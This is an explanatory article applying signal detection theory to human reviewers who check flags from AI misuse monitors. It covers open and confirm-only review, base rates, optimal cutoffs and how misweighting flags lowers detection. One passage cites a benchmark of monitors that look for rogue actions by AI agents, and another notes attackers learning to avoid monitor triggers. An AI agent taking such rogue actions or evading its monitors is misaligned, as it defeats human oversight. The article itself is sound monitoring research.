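# When a human reviewer makes an AI misuse monitor's detection worse

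## How reviewers and monitors are paired, and how detection is measured

Companies that run AI chatbots use software to check conversations for signs of misuse, such as planning an attack or running a fraud, and trained staff look at what the software picks out. A *monitor* here means an AI system that examines each case and either *flags* it as misuse or does not. The *reviewer* is the person who examines the case, knows whether the monitor flagged it, and makes the final decision.

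Suppose a user asks a chatbot which entrances of a railway station have the fewest guards at rush hour, and the monitor flags the conversation. The reviewer scrolls up, finds three chapters of a thriller set in that station, and dismisses the flag. If the user is a novelist, this spares them a wrongful ban, but if the chapters are a cover story, the flag was correct and the reviewer has let an attacker go.

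Over thousands of cases, the reviewer's good and bad dismissals can make detection better or worse overall. Sometimes the pair detects misuse less well than the monitor alone, or less well than the reviewer alone. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, mostly explains when this happens.

### Why companies add reviewers

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a typical sequence. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other automated tools search for possible violations. When they flag an account or a conversation, trained staff review it with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, then act on it, escalate it or dismiss it. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up worrying signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

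Fairness to users is another reason. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar mix of classifiers and human review, and says the classifiers must, among other things, limit enforcement against harmless content. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

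Accountability also matters. Berger, Analytis and colleagues point out in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) that the law can hold a human expert, but not an algorithm, responsible for a decision. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk.

A company could want a human reviewer for fairness and accountability even if the reviewer didn't improve detection. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human "does not inherently ensure better outcomes", and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human overseers can introduce their own errors and biases.

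### Evidence, cutoffs and d′

Signal detection theory grew out of work in the 1950s on picking signals out of noisy communication channels. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy introduces it with a person on a foggy street who hears something like footsteps, sees a vague outline, and has to decide whether anyone is there. The theory assumes that the person combines these clues into a single number, the strength of the evidence. That number is higher on average when someone is there, but it varies, so it can be high when the street is empty or low when someone is there.

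Suppose a detector, human or machine, gives every conversation a score for how much it looks like misuse. The scores of harmless conversations form a bell curve, and the scores of misuse form another of the same width, centered on a higher score. The curves overlap because some harmless conversations score high, such as those where novelists ask alarming questions, and some misuse scores low because careful attackers ask bland questions.

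The detector labels a case "misuse" when the evidence score is above a *cutoff*. The *hit rate* is the share of true misuse cases that it labels misuse, shown by the part of the right-hand curve above the cutoff. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it labels misuse, shown by the part of the left-hand curve above the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff raises both rates, so while the curves stay where they are, the detector can reduce misses only by raising more false alarms.

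How far apart the curves stand is the detector's *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". The unit is the standard deviation, the usual measure of a bell curve's width. The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into standard deviations. A proportion of 50% has a z of 0, 84% has a z of about +1, 98% about +2, and 16% about −1.

A monitor with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 2, since z(84%) is 0.99, z(16%) is −0.99, and the difference is 1.98. The curves give the same answer. The cutoff is about one standard deviation above the middle of the harmless curve, because 16% of harmless cases score above it. It is also about one standard deviation below the middle of the misuse curve, because 84% of misuse cases score above it. The two middles are therefore about two standard deviations apart.

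d′ separates ability from willingness to say "yes", while percent correct mixes them up. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science has an example from memory research, in which people must say whether they have seen a face before. One person recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also half of the new ones. Both have a d′ of about 2, so their memories are about equally good. But with equal numbers of old and new faces, the first scores 84% correct and the second only 74%, because the second says "yes" on weaker evidence.

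Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this approach to people who check AI outputs, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains why it matters for them. An overseer's accuracy can change because they tell good work from bad more clearly or because they have become more suspicious. A reviewer with a badly placed cutoff may need only new instructions, while a reviewer with a low d′ needs better evidence, more time or more training.

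d′ assumes two bell curves of equal width, and real data often depart from that. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science considers the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms at every cutoff a more robust measure for applied work, but a detector that outputs only yes or no gives a single point on that curve. The formula for d′ also fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is to shift the count by half a case, so that 25 hits out of 25 become 24.5, or 98%. When there are very few true cases, as there may be in a test of misuse detection, this shift changes d′ considerably.

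### Why most flags can be false

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are misuse. It largely determines how likely a flagged case is to be misuse, but nothing described so far depends on it.

In a batch of 10,000 conversations with a 1% base rate of misuse, the monitor with d′ of 2 would flag 84 of the 100 misuse conversations and 16% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 1,584. A reviewer would then see 1,668 flagged conversations, 95% of them harmless. If half of the batch were misuse, 84% of the same monitor's flags would be correct at the same cutoff.

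The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) made this point about screening government staff for spies. The council assumed a lie detector better than any real one. If 10,000 criminal suspects take the test and half are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the cutoff. If 10,000 employees take it and 10 are spies, between 0.5% and 5% of those who fail are spies. Across the range the council examined, the base rate mattered far more than the test's accuracy or cutoff.

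The same arithmetic applies to current AI detectors. *StepShield* (2026) tests monitors that look for rogue actions by AI agents, a problem related to misuse by people. Its best monitor had a hit rate of 95.4% and a false alarm rate of 5.6%, which gives a d′ of about 3.3. In a test set where 8.1% of cases were rogue, about 60% of its flags were correct. If 1% of cases were rogue, only about 15% of its flags would be correct at the same hit and false alarm rates. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests AI tools for spotting faulty citations, reports that 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct when 2% of citations are bad.

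A pile of mostly false flags doesn't prove that someone has set the cutoff badly. The best cutoff depends on the base rate and on what each kind of mistake costs. In Landy's derivation, measured in standard deviations above the middle of the harmless curve, it comes to

best cutoff = d′/2 + (1/d′) × [ln(harmless cases / misuse cases) + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

The first logarithm raises the cutoff when misuse is rare, and the second lowers it when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. With d′ of 2, a base rate of 1%, and misses and false alarms treated as equally bad, the best cutoff is 3.3. The monitor would catch about 10 of the 100 misuse cases and raise around five false alarms. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two logarithms cancel and the best cutoff is 1, which gives the monitor that catches 84% of misuse cases but is wrong in 95% of its flags.

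Airport baggage screeners and radiologists face the same opposing pressures, since their targets are rare and missing one is terrible. Landy reports that when base rates or payoffs change, people in experiments usually move their cutoff in the right direction, but not far enough. A reviewer looking for rare misuse may well also adjust too little.

### Three ways to pair them

In *open review* the reviewer examines every case, flagged or not, and knows the monitor's verdict on it. The reviewer can dismiss false flags and catch misuse that the monitor missed. The monitor's verdict is also evidence, so the reviewer should require less additional proof of misuse when a case is flagged and more when it isn't. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) expresses this as two cutoffs instead of one, with the monitor's verdict determining which applies.

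In *confirm-only review*, the reviewer sees only the flagged cases and can uphold or dismiss each flag. This is cheap, and may be the only arrangement a service with millions of users can afford. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* states that experts review this material only when a classifier has flagged it. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes a slightly broader role for staff, who may confirm or correct the classification of flagged content and may also step in when the automated review is not confident enough. In a strictly confirm-only system, cases the monitor misses never reach a person, so the reviewer can remove hits but cannot add any.

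In the third arrangement, the monitor and a person judge the case without knowing each other's answer, and a fixed rule combines their verdicts. The rule might count a case as misuse if either verdict is misuse, or only if both are. Berger and colleagues studied a version in which a second person breaks the tie whenever the AI and the first person disagree. They compared it with the usual practice of showing a person the AI's advice, using 10 existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. Keeping the verdicts separate was more accurate on all 10, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

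The gain from separate verdicts came from cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first judgment. When the AI was right in these cases, people who saw its advice took it only 34% of the time, whereas independent tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice rejected it 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the tiebreakers. Separate verdicts did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. The result may not carry over to misuse, where a monitor can be right about most conversations and still wrong about most of those it flags.

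### What "worse" can mean

Whether a reviewer makes detection worse depends on the measure used and on whether the pair is compared with the monitor alone or the reviewer alone. The simplest measure is the number of hits, the cases of misuse the pair catches. A stricter one is *combined sensitivity*, the d′ computed from the pair's final decisions. The third is expected harm, the sum of misses and false alarms, each weighted by the harm it does.

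These choices can reverse the answer to whether a reviewer makes detection worse. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 conversations, 100 of them misuse, under open review. It shows two ways the same reviewer might behave once the flags are visible. A doubting reviewer readily dismisses flags, while a hasty one upholds every flag and adds many more on slight evidence. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

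| Who decides | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 50 | Cost if a miss costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 16 | 1,584 | 2,384 | 9,584 |
| Reviewer alone | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 30 | 495 | 1,995 | 15,495 |
| Pair, doubting reviewer | 76% | 3% | 2.6 | 24 | 297 | 1,497 | 12,297 |
| Pair, hasty reviewer | 90% | 35% | 1.7 | 10 | 3,465 | 3,965 | 8,465 |

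Adding the doubting reviewer to the monitor loses eight hits but raises d′ from 2.0 to 2.6. The pair is an improvement on the monitor alone only if a miss is less than about 160 times as bad as a false alarm. The pair is better than the reviewer alone on every measure.

The hasty reviewer is the opposite case, in which hits go up and d′ goes down. If a miss costs 500, this pair has the lowest total cost of the four, but the low d′ still does harm, because the company could have done better by dropping the reviewer and lowering the monitor's own cutoff. A monitor with d′ of 2 reaches the same 90% hit rate at a false alarm rate of about 24%, or some 2,400 false alarms, compared with the pair's 3,465. New instructions can reverse a loss of hits if it comes only from a misplaced cutoff, but no change of cutoff can reverse a loss of d′, because information the monitor had is missing from the final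 decisions.

The most demanding standard is *complementarity*, where the pair outperforms its better member alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and rank it as the hardest of three goals for oversight, above taking over when an AI system fails and catching its errors. The pair with the doubting reviewer meets this standard on d′, scoring 2.6 against 2.2 for its better member, but it has fewer hits than the monitor alone.

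## Theory: what a reviewer can add, and what the wrong weight costs

In open review, the reviewer sees both the conversation and the monitor's verdict on it. If the monitor does better than chance, its verdict is informative, so a reviewer who uses it correctly should do at least as well as one who never sees it. Meyer and Kuchar (2021), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much better a person can do by using such a verdict correctly. The gain is often small, and a reviewer who gives the verdict too much or too little weight can do worse by several times that amount.

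### The model and its six assumptions

Robinson and Sorkin published the model in 1985 as the contingent criterion model ("criterion" means cutoff). The monitor classifies the case first, and the reviewer then applies the lower of two cutoffs if the monitor flagged it and the higher one if it didn't. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes this as the usual account of how people work with aids that give only a yes-or-no output.

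The pair's hit rate is a mixture of the reviewer's hit rates on flagged and unflagged cases. If h is the monitor's hit rate, then

pair's hit rate = h × (reviewer's hit rate on flagged misuse) + (1 − h) × (reviewer's hit rate on unflagged misuse)

The pair's false alarm rate is the same kind of mixture, with the monitor's false alarm rate, f, in place of h. The combined d′ is calculated as usual from the pair's hit and false alarm rates.

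Meyer and Kuchar make six assumptions:

1. The reviewer and the organisation attach the same costs to mistakes.
2. Those costs don't depend on what the monitor did, so a missed attack is equally bad with or without a flag.
3. The reviewer's evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, and a flag doesn't change them.
4. Cases are independent of one another over time.
5. Among misuse cases, the reviewer's evidence is unrelated to the monitor's, and the same holds among harmless cases.
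6. The monitor and the reviewer each answer yes or no.

Most of these assumptions fit misuse review poorly. A reviewer who dismisses a correct flag leaves a record of the mistake, and may expect more blame for it than for missing a case that nobody flagged. A banned attacker who opens new accounts produces a run of related cases. OpenAI's staff can escalate a case as well as act on it or dismiss it. On the third assumption, Meyer and Kuchar cite a 1995 experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto in which people seemed to have a different d′ when an alert was present, perhaps because they looked more carefully.

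The fifth assumption probably matters most, because a reviewer and a monitor that read the same conversation will often make the same mistakes. Meyer and Kuchar say their estimates of the benefit are probably too high for this reason.

### Two cutoffs from Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. If 1% of conversations are misuse, the odds of misuse are 1 to 99 before anyone looks. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common that evidence is in misuse than in harmless conversations:

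odds of misuse = base odds × likelihood ratio of the monitor's verdict × likelihood ratio of the reviewer's own evidence

The likelihood ratio of a flag is h/f, and that of "no flag" is (1 − h)/(1 − f). For the monitor with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%, these ratios are 5.3 and 1/5.3.

To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the reviewer should decide "misuse" when the odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Rearranging gives the lowest likelihood ratio that the reviewer's own evidence has to reach:

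after a flag: B × f/h

after no flag: B × (1 − f)/(1 − h)

Here B = (harmless cases / misuse cases) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Suppose again that 1% of conversations are misuse and that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so B is 1. Without a monitor, the reviewer should decide "misuse" whenever the evidence favours misuse. After a flag, the reviewer should decide "misuse" unless the evidence favours innocence by more than 5.3 to 1. If the monitor doesn't flag the conversation, the reviewer should decide "misuse" only if the evidence favours it by more than 5.3 to 1. In the case of the user who asked about guards at a railway station, the reviewer should dismiss the flag because of the thriller chapters only if a conversation like that one, chapters included, is more than 5.3 times as common among harmless users as among attackers.

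Dividing the second threshold by the first gives the gap between them:

warranted gap = h(1 − f) / [f(1 − h)]

For this monitor the gap is a factor of 28, meaning the reviewer should demand evidence 28 times as strong to decide "misuse" in an unflagged case as in a flagged one. The warranted gap depends only on the monitor's accuracy, because B cancels out and the formula doesn't include the reviewer's d′. Meyer and Kuchar credit this result to Murrell (1977). If misuse becomes rarer or false alarms become more serious, both thresholds rise by the same factor, so the gap stays the same.

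*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* converts each threshold to a cutoff on the reviewer's evidence scale by dividing the threshold's natural logarithm by the reviewer's d′. The result is the cutoff's distance from the midpoint between the two bell curves. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 28 whatever the reviewer's d′. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 needs cutoffs of −1.67 and +1.67 to match them. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 needs only −0.83 and +0.83, because each step along the scale is stronger evidence for a more able reviewer.

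Meyer and Kuchar's own example is less symmetrical. The monitor and the reviewer both have a d′ of 1, half the cases are true, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The monitor's low cutoff gives it a hit rate of 79% and a false alarm rate of 42%. The reviewer's best cutoff is −0.69 without a monitor. A flag lowers it to −1.32, and the absence of a flag raises it to 0.31. The second shift is larger because a monitor that flags this often rarely misses a true case, so the absence of a flag is stronger evidence than a flag.

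The *weight on the flag* is the reviewer's actual gap divided by the warranted one, with both measured as logarithms. If the warranted factor is 28, a reviewer with a weight of one half uses a factor of √28, or about 5.3. A reviewer with a weight of 0 applies the same standard to every case and so ignores the monitor. As the weight grows without limit, the reviewer approaches copying the monitor's verdict every time.

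### The most the pair can achieve

If the monitor passed on its full evidence score instead of a yes or no, and the reviewer combined it with their own evidence in the best way, the combined d′ would be

√(d′H² + d′A²)

where H stands for the human and A for the automated aid. This is the ceiling for two detectors with independent errors. A flag falls short of it because it doesn't distinguish a case just above the monitor's cutoff from one far above it.

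To find the best result with a flag, Meyer and Kuchar tried a range of cutoffs for the monitor, and for each one gave the reviewer the two correct cutoffs. They then fitted a simple formula to the results:

combined d′ ≈ √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 × d′H × d′A)

The table compares the three quantities for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.

| Monitor's d′ | Better member alone | Best d′ with a flag | Approximation | Ceiling with full evidence |
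|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.10 | 2.24 |

Pairing a reviewer with a monitor helps most when the two are equally good. If the monitor has a d′ of 2, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 can raise the pair's d′ by only 0.06, even with perfect use of the monitor's flag. The same reviewer could raise it by 0.24, four times as much, if the monitor reported its score instead of only a flag.

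The approximation accounts for 99.7% of the variation in Meyer and Kuchar's computed values, but it is too rough for judging small gains. For monitors with d′ of 0.5 and 2, its error is around half the gain it estimates. When the reviewer's d′ is less than 0.3 times the monitor's, the formula gives a combined d′ below the monitor's own, such as 1.98 for a reviewer of 0.3 and a monitor of 2. This shortfall is never much more than 1%, and it is an error of fit, because a reviewer making the best use of the flag could always copy the monitor and score 2.

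A second detector can be very valuable when true cases are rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases with a false alarm rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. If only one has reported and the result is positive, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both report a positive, it is 83%. If treatment is justified only above 50%, neither detector alone could justify treating anyone, but together they would identify about half of the people with the disease. The two detectors in this example are equally accurate, each with a d′ of about 2.9.

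### When the monitor is the better detector

In this example, the monitor has a d′ of 2 and the reviewer has a d′ of 1. Both use symmetric cutoffs, meaning that each has equal rates of missed misuse and false alarms. *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making* (Sorkin, 2002) converts these values to about 84% and 69% of cases correct. The table shows the results of open review for 1,000 misuse cases and 1,000 harmless ones at different weights on the flag.

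| Weight on the flag | True flags dismissed | Missed misuse found | Misuse caught, of 1,000 | False alarms, of 1,000 | Combined d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reviewer alone) | 260 | 110 | 691 | 309 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 151 | 85 | 775 | 225 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 77 | 59 | 823 | 177 | 1.86 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 40 | 841 | 159 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 13 | 19 | 848 | 152 | 2.06 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 844 | 156 | 2.02 |
| No limit (monitor alone) | 0 | 0 | 841 | 159 | 2.00 |

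(The row for a weight of 1 is one case out because of rounding.)

With the correct weight, the reviewer adds about seven hits to the monitor's 841 and removes about seven false alarms. With half the correct weight, the pair catches 18 fewer cases than the monitor alone and raises 18 more false alarms. With a quarter of it, the pair catches 66 fewer cases. The pair matches the monitor at about 0.7 of the correct weight, where the reviewer dismisses 40 true flags and finds 40 cases that the monitor missed.

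So this reviewer can gain seven cases by giving the monitor's flag exactly the right weight, but loses more than twice as many by giving it half that weight. Half the weight also wouldn't feel like neglecting the monitor, because the reviewer would still demand evidence 5.3 times as strong for an unflagged case as for a flagged one, although the correct factor is 28.

Under-weighting the monitor can also make the reviewer look more productive. With the correct weight, the reviewer dismisses only 12% of the monitor's false flags, so a manager might question whether the reviewer is needed. With half the correct weight, the reviewer dismisses 37% of them, but also decides "misuse" on 9% of the harmless cases the monitor didn't flag, and there are over five times as many of those cases as false flags. A manager who audits only the dismissed flags would see the false alarms the reviewer removed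 but miss the larger number the reviewer created.

Over-weighting the monitor does no comparable harm here. At a weight of 1.5, the pair still catches 844, and as the weight rises further, the total falls towards the 841 that the monitor catches alone, but never below it.

The reviewer's room for error depends on how much the two members differ in ability. With a reviewer whose d′ is 1.5, the same monitor's break-even weight falls to about 0.4, and the best result rises to 872 cases. With a reviewer whose d′ is 1 and a monitor whose d′ is 3, the break-even weight rises to about 0.87. The monitor then catches 933 cases alone, and a perfect reviewer adds less than one. A reviewer with half the correct weight lowers the total to 915. Meyer and Kuchar describe this as a small window of trust within which the pair does better than either member, and warn that when abilities are very different,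 small shifts in trust can cause significant losses.

Amin and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. The improvement from showing someone an AI's output equals the value of the information it adds, minus a penalty for how the person uses it. If the person uses it perfectly, the penalty is zero and the AI can't make them worse. The exact equation applies to measures such as squared error, which score estimates instead of yes-or-no decisions, but the same subtraction describes the example if we start with the monitor and add the reviewer. The reviewer's evidence adds at most seven hits, and the penalty for giving it half weight is 25.

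A reviewer might not shift cutoffs at all, and might instead follow some simpler rule. Bartlett and McCarley set out several such rules as mathematical models. Applied to the same monitor and reviewer, they give these results:

| How the pair decides | Misuse caught, of 1,000 | Combined d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Combine full evidence, weighted by ability | 868 | 2.24 |
| Combine full evidence, weighted equally | 856 | 2.12 |
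| Use the two correct cutoffs | 848 | 2.06 |
| Always follow the better detector | 841 | 2.00 |
| Decide "misuse" if either one does | 951 | 1.86 |
| Decide "misuse" only if both do | 582 | 1.86 |
| In a disagreement, follow the monitor 84% of the time | 818 | 1.81 |
| In a disagreement, toss a coin | 766 | 1.45 |

The rule of deferring to the monitor 84% of the time is known as probability matching, because that is how often the monitor is right. It is worse than always deferring, since the reviewer overrules the monitor on a random 16% of disagreements, and the monitor is more likely to be right in a random disagreement. Overruling helps only when the reviewer's own evidence is unusually strong, and the two correct cutoffs limit it to those cases.

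Meyer and Kuchar cite a 1992 result by Papastavrou and Athans that supports ranking the third row above those below it. If everyone makes the best use of their information, giving the second detector the first one's verdict is always at least as good as combining separate verdicts afterwards.

### When the reviewer is the better detector

Now suppose the abilities are reversed, so that the reviewer has a d′ of 1 and the monitor a d′ of 0.5. With a symmetric cutoff again, the monitor has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 40%. Its flag multiplies the odds of misuse by only 1.5, and the reviewer's thresholds with and without a flag should differ by a factor of 2.2.

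The reviewer alone catches 691 of 1,000 misuse cases. With the correct weight on the flag, the pair catches 705 and has a combined d′ of 1.08. At a weight of 2, the pair still catches 694. The break-even weight is about 2.1. At a weight of 3, the pair catches 669, with a combined d′ of about 0.87, so the flags make the reviewer worse even though they carry real information. As the weight increases without limit, the total falls toward the 599 that the monitor catches alone.

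With a monitor this weak, a reviewer can easily reach a weight of 3, which means demanding evidence 11 times as strong in unflagged cases as in flagged ones. With the monitor of d′ 2, the same behaviour would give a weight of about 0.7, which is under-weighting. A reviewer with a fixed habit of deference could therefore be close to break-even with one monitor and make detection much worse with another. If a company replaces its monitor, or the monitor gets worse because attackers have learned to avoid its triggers, the correct weight changes and the reviewer's old habits may no longer fit.

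Ignoring a weak monitor does very little harm. A reviewer who gives these flags zero weight loses only the 14 cases the flags could have added, and any weight between zero and the correct one recovers some of them. With the strong monitor, the safe mistake was instead to copy the flags.

Berger and colleagues find the same reversal with a different model. They treat the decision to take advice as a detection task, in which a hit is accepting correct advice and a false alarm is accepting wrong advice. In their model, a general willingness to take the AI's advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can reduce it when the person is more accurate.

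Their equation also shows that the range of human accuracy in which a pair beats both of its members can be narrow. Suppose that errors are independent, that the AI is right in 77% of cases, and that anyone who at first disagrees with it accepts 34% of its correct advice and 20% of its wrong advice. The pair would then beat the AI only if the person were right at least 73% of the time unaided, and the advice would make the person worse if they were right more than 85% of the time unaided.

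### Why two equals don't fall below either one

When monitor and reviewer both have a d′ of 1, each alone catches 691 of 1,000 misuse cases. With the correct weight, the pair catches 742. It catches 731 with half the correct weight, 720 with double and 699 with triple. At any positive weight, the pair catches at least 691.

At a weight of zero, the reviewer uses one cutoff for every case, so the pair performs exactly like the reviewer alone. A slightly higher weight lowers the cutoff for flagged cases and raises it for unflagged ones, so the reviewer upholds a few more flags on weak evidence and clears a few unflagged cases that had looked slightly suspicious. This helps as long as the monitor's verdict is stronger evidence than the reviewer's own in those borderline cases. With symmetric cutoffs, that is true at every weight below 1. At a weight of 1 the two are equally strong, and above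 1 the reviewer starts to let the monitor's verdict override their own stronger evidence.

Detection therefore rises from the reviewer's own level at a weight of 0 to a peak at a weight of 1, then falls towards the monitor's level without reaching it. If the reviewer and the monitor are equally good, the pair detects more than either would alone at any positive weight. If one is better, the pair detects less than that member would alone when the weight is too low (if the reviewer is weaker) or too high (if the monitor is weaker). An equally good pair could do worse than both members only if the weight were negative, meaning that the reviewer treated a flag as a sign of innocence.

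| Better detector | Harmful error | Baseline the pair can fall below | Effect of the opposite error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Too little weight on the flag | Monitor alone | The pair sinks towards the monitor's level, but not below it |
| Reviewer | Too much weight on the flag | Reviewer alone | The pair sinks towards the reviewer's level, but not below it |
| Neither | None, if the weight is positive | Neither | Both errors only reduce the gain |

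A company that compares the pair only with the reviewer working alone will not notice the problem in the first row. At half weight, the reviewer and the strong monitor together catch 823 cases. That is more than the 691 the reviewer catches alone, but fewer than the 841 the monitor would have caught alone. Meyer and Kuchar interpret earlier experiments as showing that people tend to give good aids too little weight and useless ones too much, which is harmful in both cases.

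### What a single d′ leaves out

The symmetric cutoffs in these examples are the best ones only if the greater harm from a miss exactly offsets the rarity of misuse, as the ratio of 99 to 1 did above. This is a strong assumption. Some kinds of misuse may be that serious, but spam probably isn't.

Suppose instead that misses and false alarms are equally bad and misuse is still 1% of cases. B is now 99, and both of the reviewer's cutoffs rise. If the monitor of d′ 2 still flags 84% of misuse and 16% of harmless cases, a reviewer of d′ 1 should use a cutoff of 2.9 for flagged cases and 6.3 for unflagged ones. In a batch of 10,000 conversations, the pair would on average catch fewer than one of the 100 cases of misuse. The pair's combined d′ would be about 1.4, below the monitor's 2, even though the reviewer's weight on the flag is exactly 1.

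The monitor's cutoff is the problem in this case. The few blatant cases that deserve action at these costs are flagged along with many mild ones, and the reviewer isn't skilled enough to pick them out. If each mistake costs 1, this pair's mistakes cost almost 100, the cost of doing nothing. The monitor alone, at its best cutoff of 3.3 standard deviations above the middle of the harmless curve, reduces the cost to 95. Adding the reviewer at that cutoff reduces it to 94, and then lowering the cutoff to 2.9 reduces it to 93, because the reviewer can remove some of the extra false flags.

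Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, pointed out that designers of alerting systems for cockpits, power plants and automated factories usually choose the cutoff that gives the system alone the best balance of hits and false alarms, which isn't the best cutoff for the system and its operator together. They also found that a system and operator together may reach only a narrow range of hit and error rates. A single detector with a given d′ can trade misses for false alarms all along its curve, but a pair with the same d′ at one setting may do much worse at another. Comparing combined d′ values is therefore safest when the pairs operate at similar hit and error rates.

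A reviewer can also weight the flag perfectly and still lose many hits. In the example with the strong monitor and symmetric costs, a reviewer who is too cautious about accusing anyone might keep the correct gap between the cutoffs for flagged and unflagged cases but set both one standard deviation too high. The pair then catches 742 of 1,000 misuse cases instead of 848, and raises 91 false alarms instead of 152. Its d′ falls only from 2.06 to 1.99. The weight on the flag measures how differently the reviewer treats flagged and unflagged cases, not how suspicious the reviewer is overall.

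The bell curves may have unequal widths. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, plotted hits against false alarms for detectors in psychology laboratories and several practical fields, on axes where bell curves produce straight lines. Straight lines fitted the data well, but their slopes varied. Curves of equal width give a slope of 1, and at any other slope a detector's d′ changes with its cutoff. For such detectors, worked figures such as the break-even weight of 0.7 would shift somewhat.

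A gap between a reviewer's fitted cutoffs also doesn't prove that they are using two cutoffs. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy of tending to agree with an aid produces such a gap. For example, the reviewer with a d′ of 1 who tosses a coin after every disagreement with the monitor decides "misuse" in 85% of flagged misuse cases and 35% of unflagged ones. An analyst who fitted the model to those decisions would find two cutoffs that the reviewer never used. The distinction matters for training, because telling a reviewer to trust the monitor more would help someone who compares evidence with badly placed cutoffs, but a coin-tosser first has to learn to consider how strong their own evidence is.

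Meyer and Kuchar add that an aid can have benefits other than better detection. Alerts can help experienced operators keep track of a complex situation, and an aid that adds nothing to d′ may still be worth having if it makes the work easier, though an aid can also add to the workload. They recommend that designers who can't show a gain in detection specify what other benefit the aid provides, and think carefully about adding it if they can't name one.

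## Theory: reviewers who see only flagged cases

Unlike a reviewer in open review, a confirm-only reviewer can't make up for wrongly dismissed flags by finding misuse that the monitor missed. The pair catches a case of misuse only if the monitor flags it and the reviewer then upholds the flag, so

pair's hit rate = h × (share of true flags the reviewer upholds)

where h is again the monitor's hit rate. The second factor can't exceed 1, so the pair's hit rate can't exceed the monitor's. Even a perfect reviewer only matches it. The pair's false alarm rate is f, the monitor's false alarm rate, times the share of false flags the reviewer upholds. A confirm-only reviewer can therefore improve detection only by removing false alarms.

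Doctors often combine two tests this way. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, show that if a diagnosis requires both tests to be positive, the combined hit rate is never higher than that of either test alone. They also show that giving the second test only to people who test positive on the first produces the same error rates as giving everyone both, with less testing. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, warn that if the first test misses many cases, the whole sequence will too, however good the second test is.

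Reviewers who see only flagged cases can still catch a large share of misuse if the monitor flags enough cases. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* used 99,489 past examinations from Norway's breast screening programme to estimate the effect of hiding images that an AI system scored as low-risk from radiologists. Hiding scores of 1 to 5 would have cut the radiologists' reading by 55.4% and missed 15 of the 688 cancers that screening had found, or 2.2%. Hiding scores of 1 to 7 would have cut reading by 70.8% and missed 21.

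### What the reviewer's dismissals cost

In this example, the monitor has a d′ of 2, the reviewer has a d′ of 1, and both use symmetric cutoffs. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are misuse, the monitor flags about 1,655 conversations in total. The table compares the monitor alone with two ways the reviewer might treat those flags.

| Who decides | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Misuse caught | False alarms | d′ |
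|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84 | 1,571 | 2.00 |
| Pair, reviewer ignores the flag | 58.2% | 4.9% | 58 | 485 | 1.86 |
| Pair, reviewer gives the flag its correct weight | 82.9% | 13.9% | 83 | 1,380 | 2.03 |

(Rounding the monitor's false alarm rate to 16% gave the slightly higher figure of 1,584 false alarms used earlier.)

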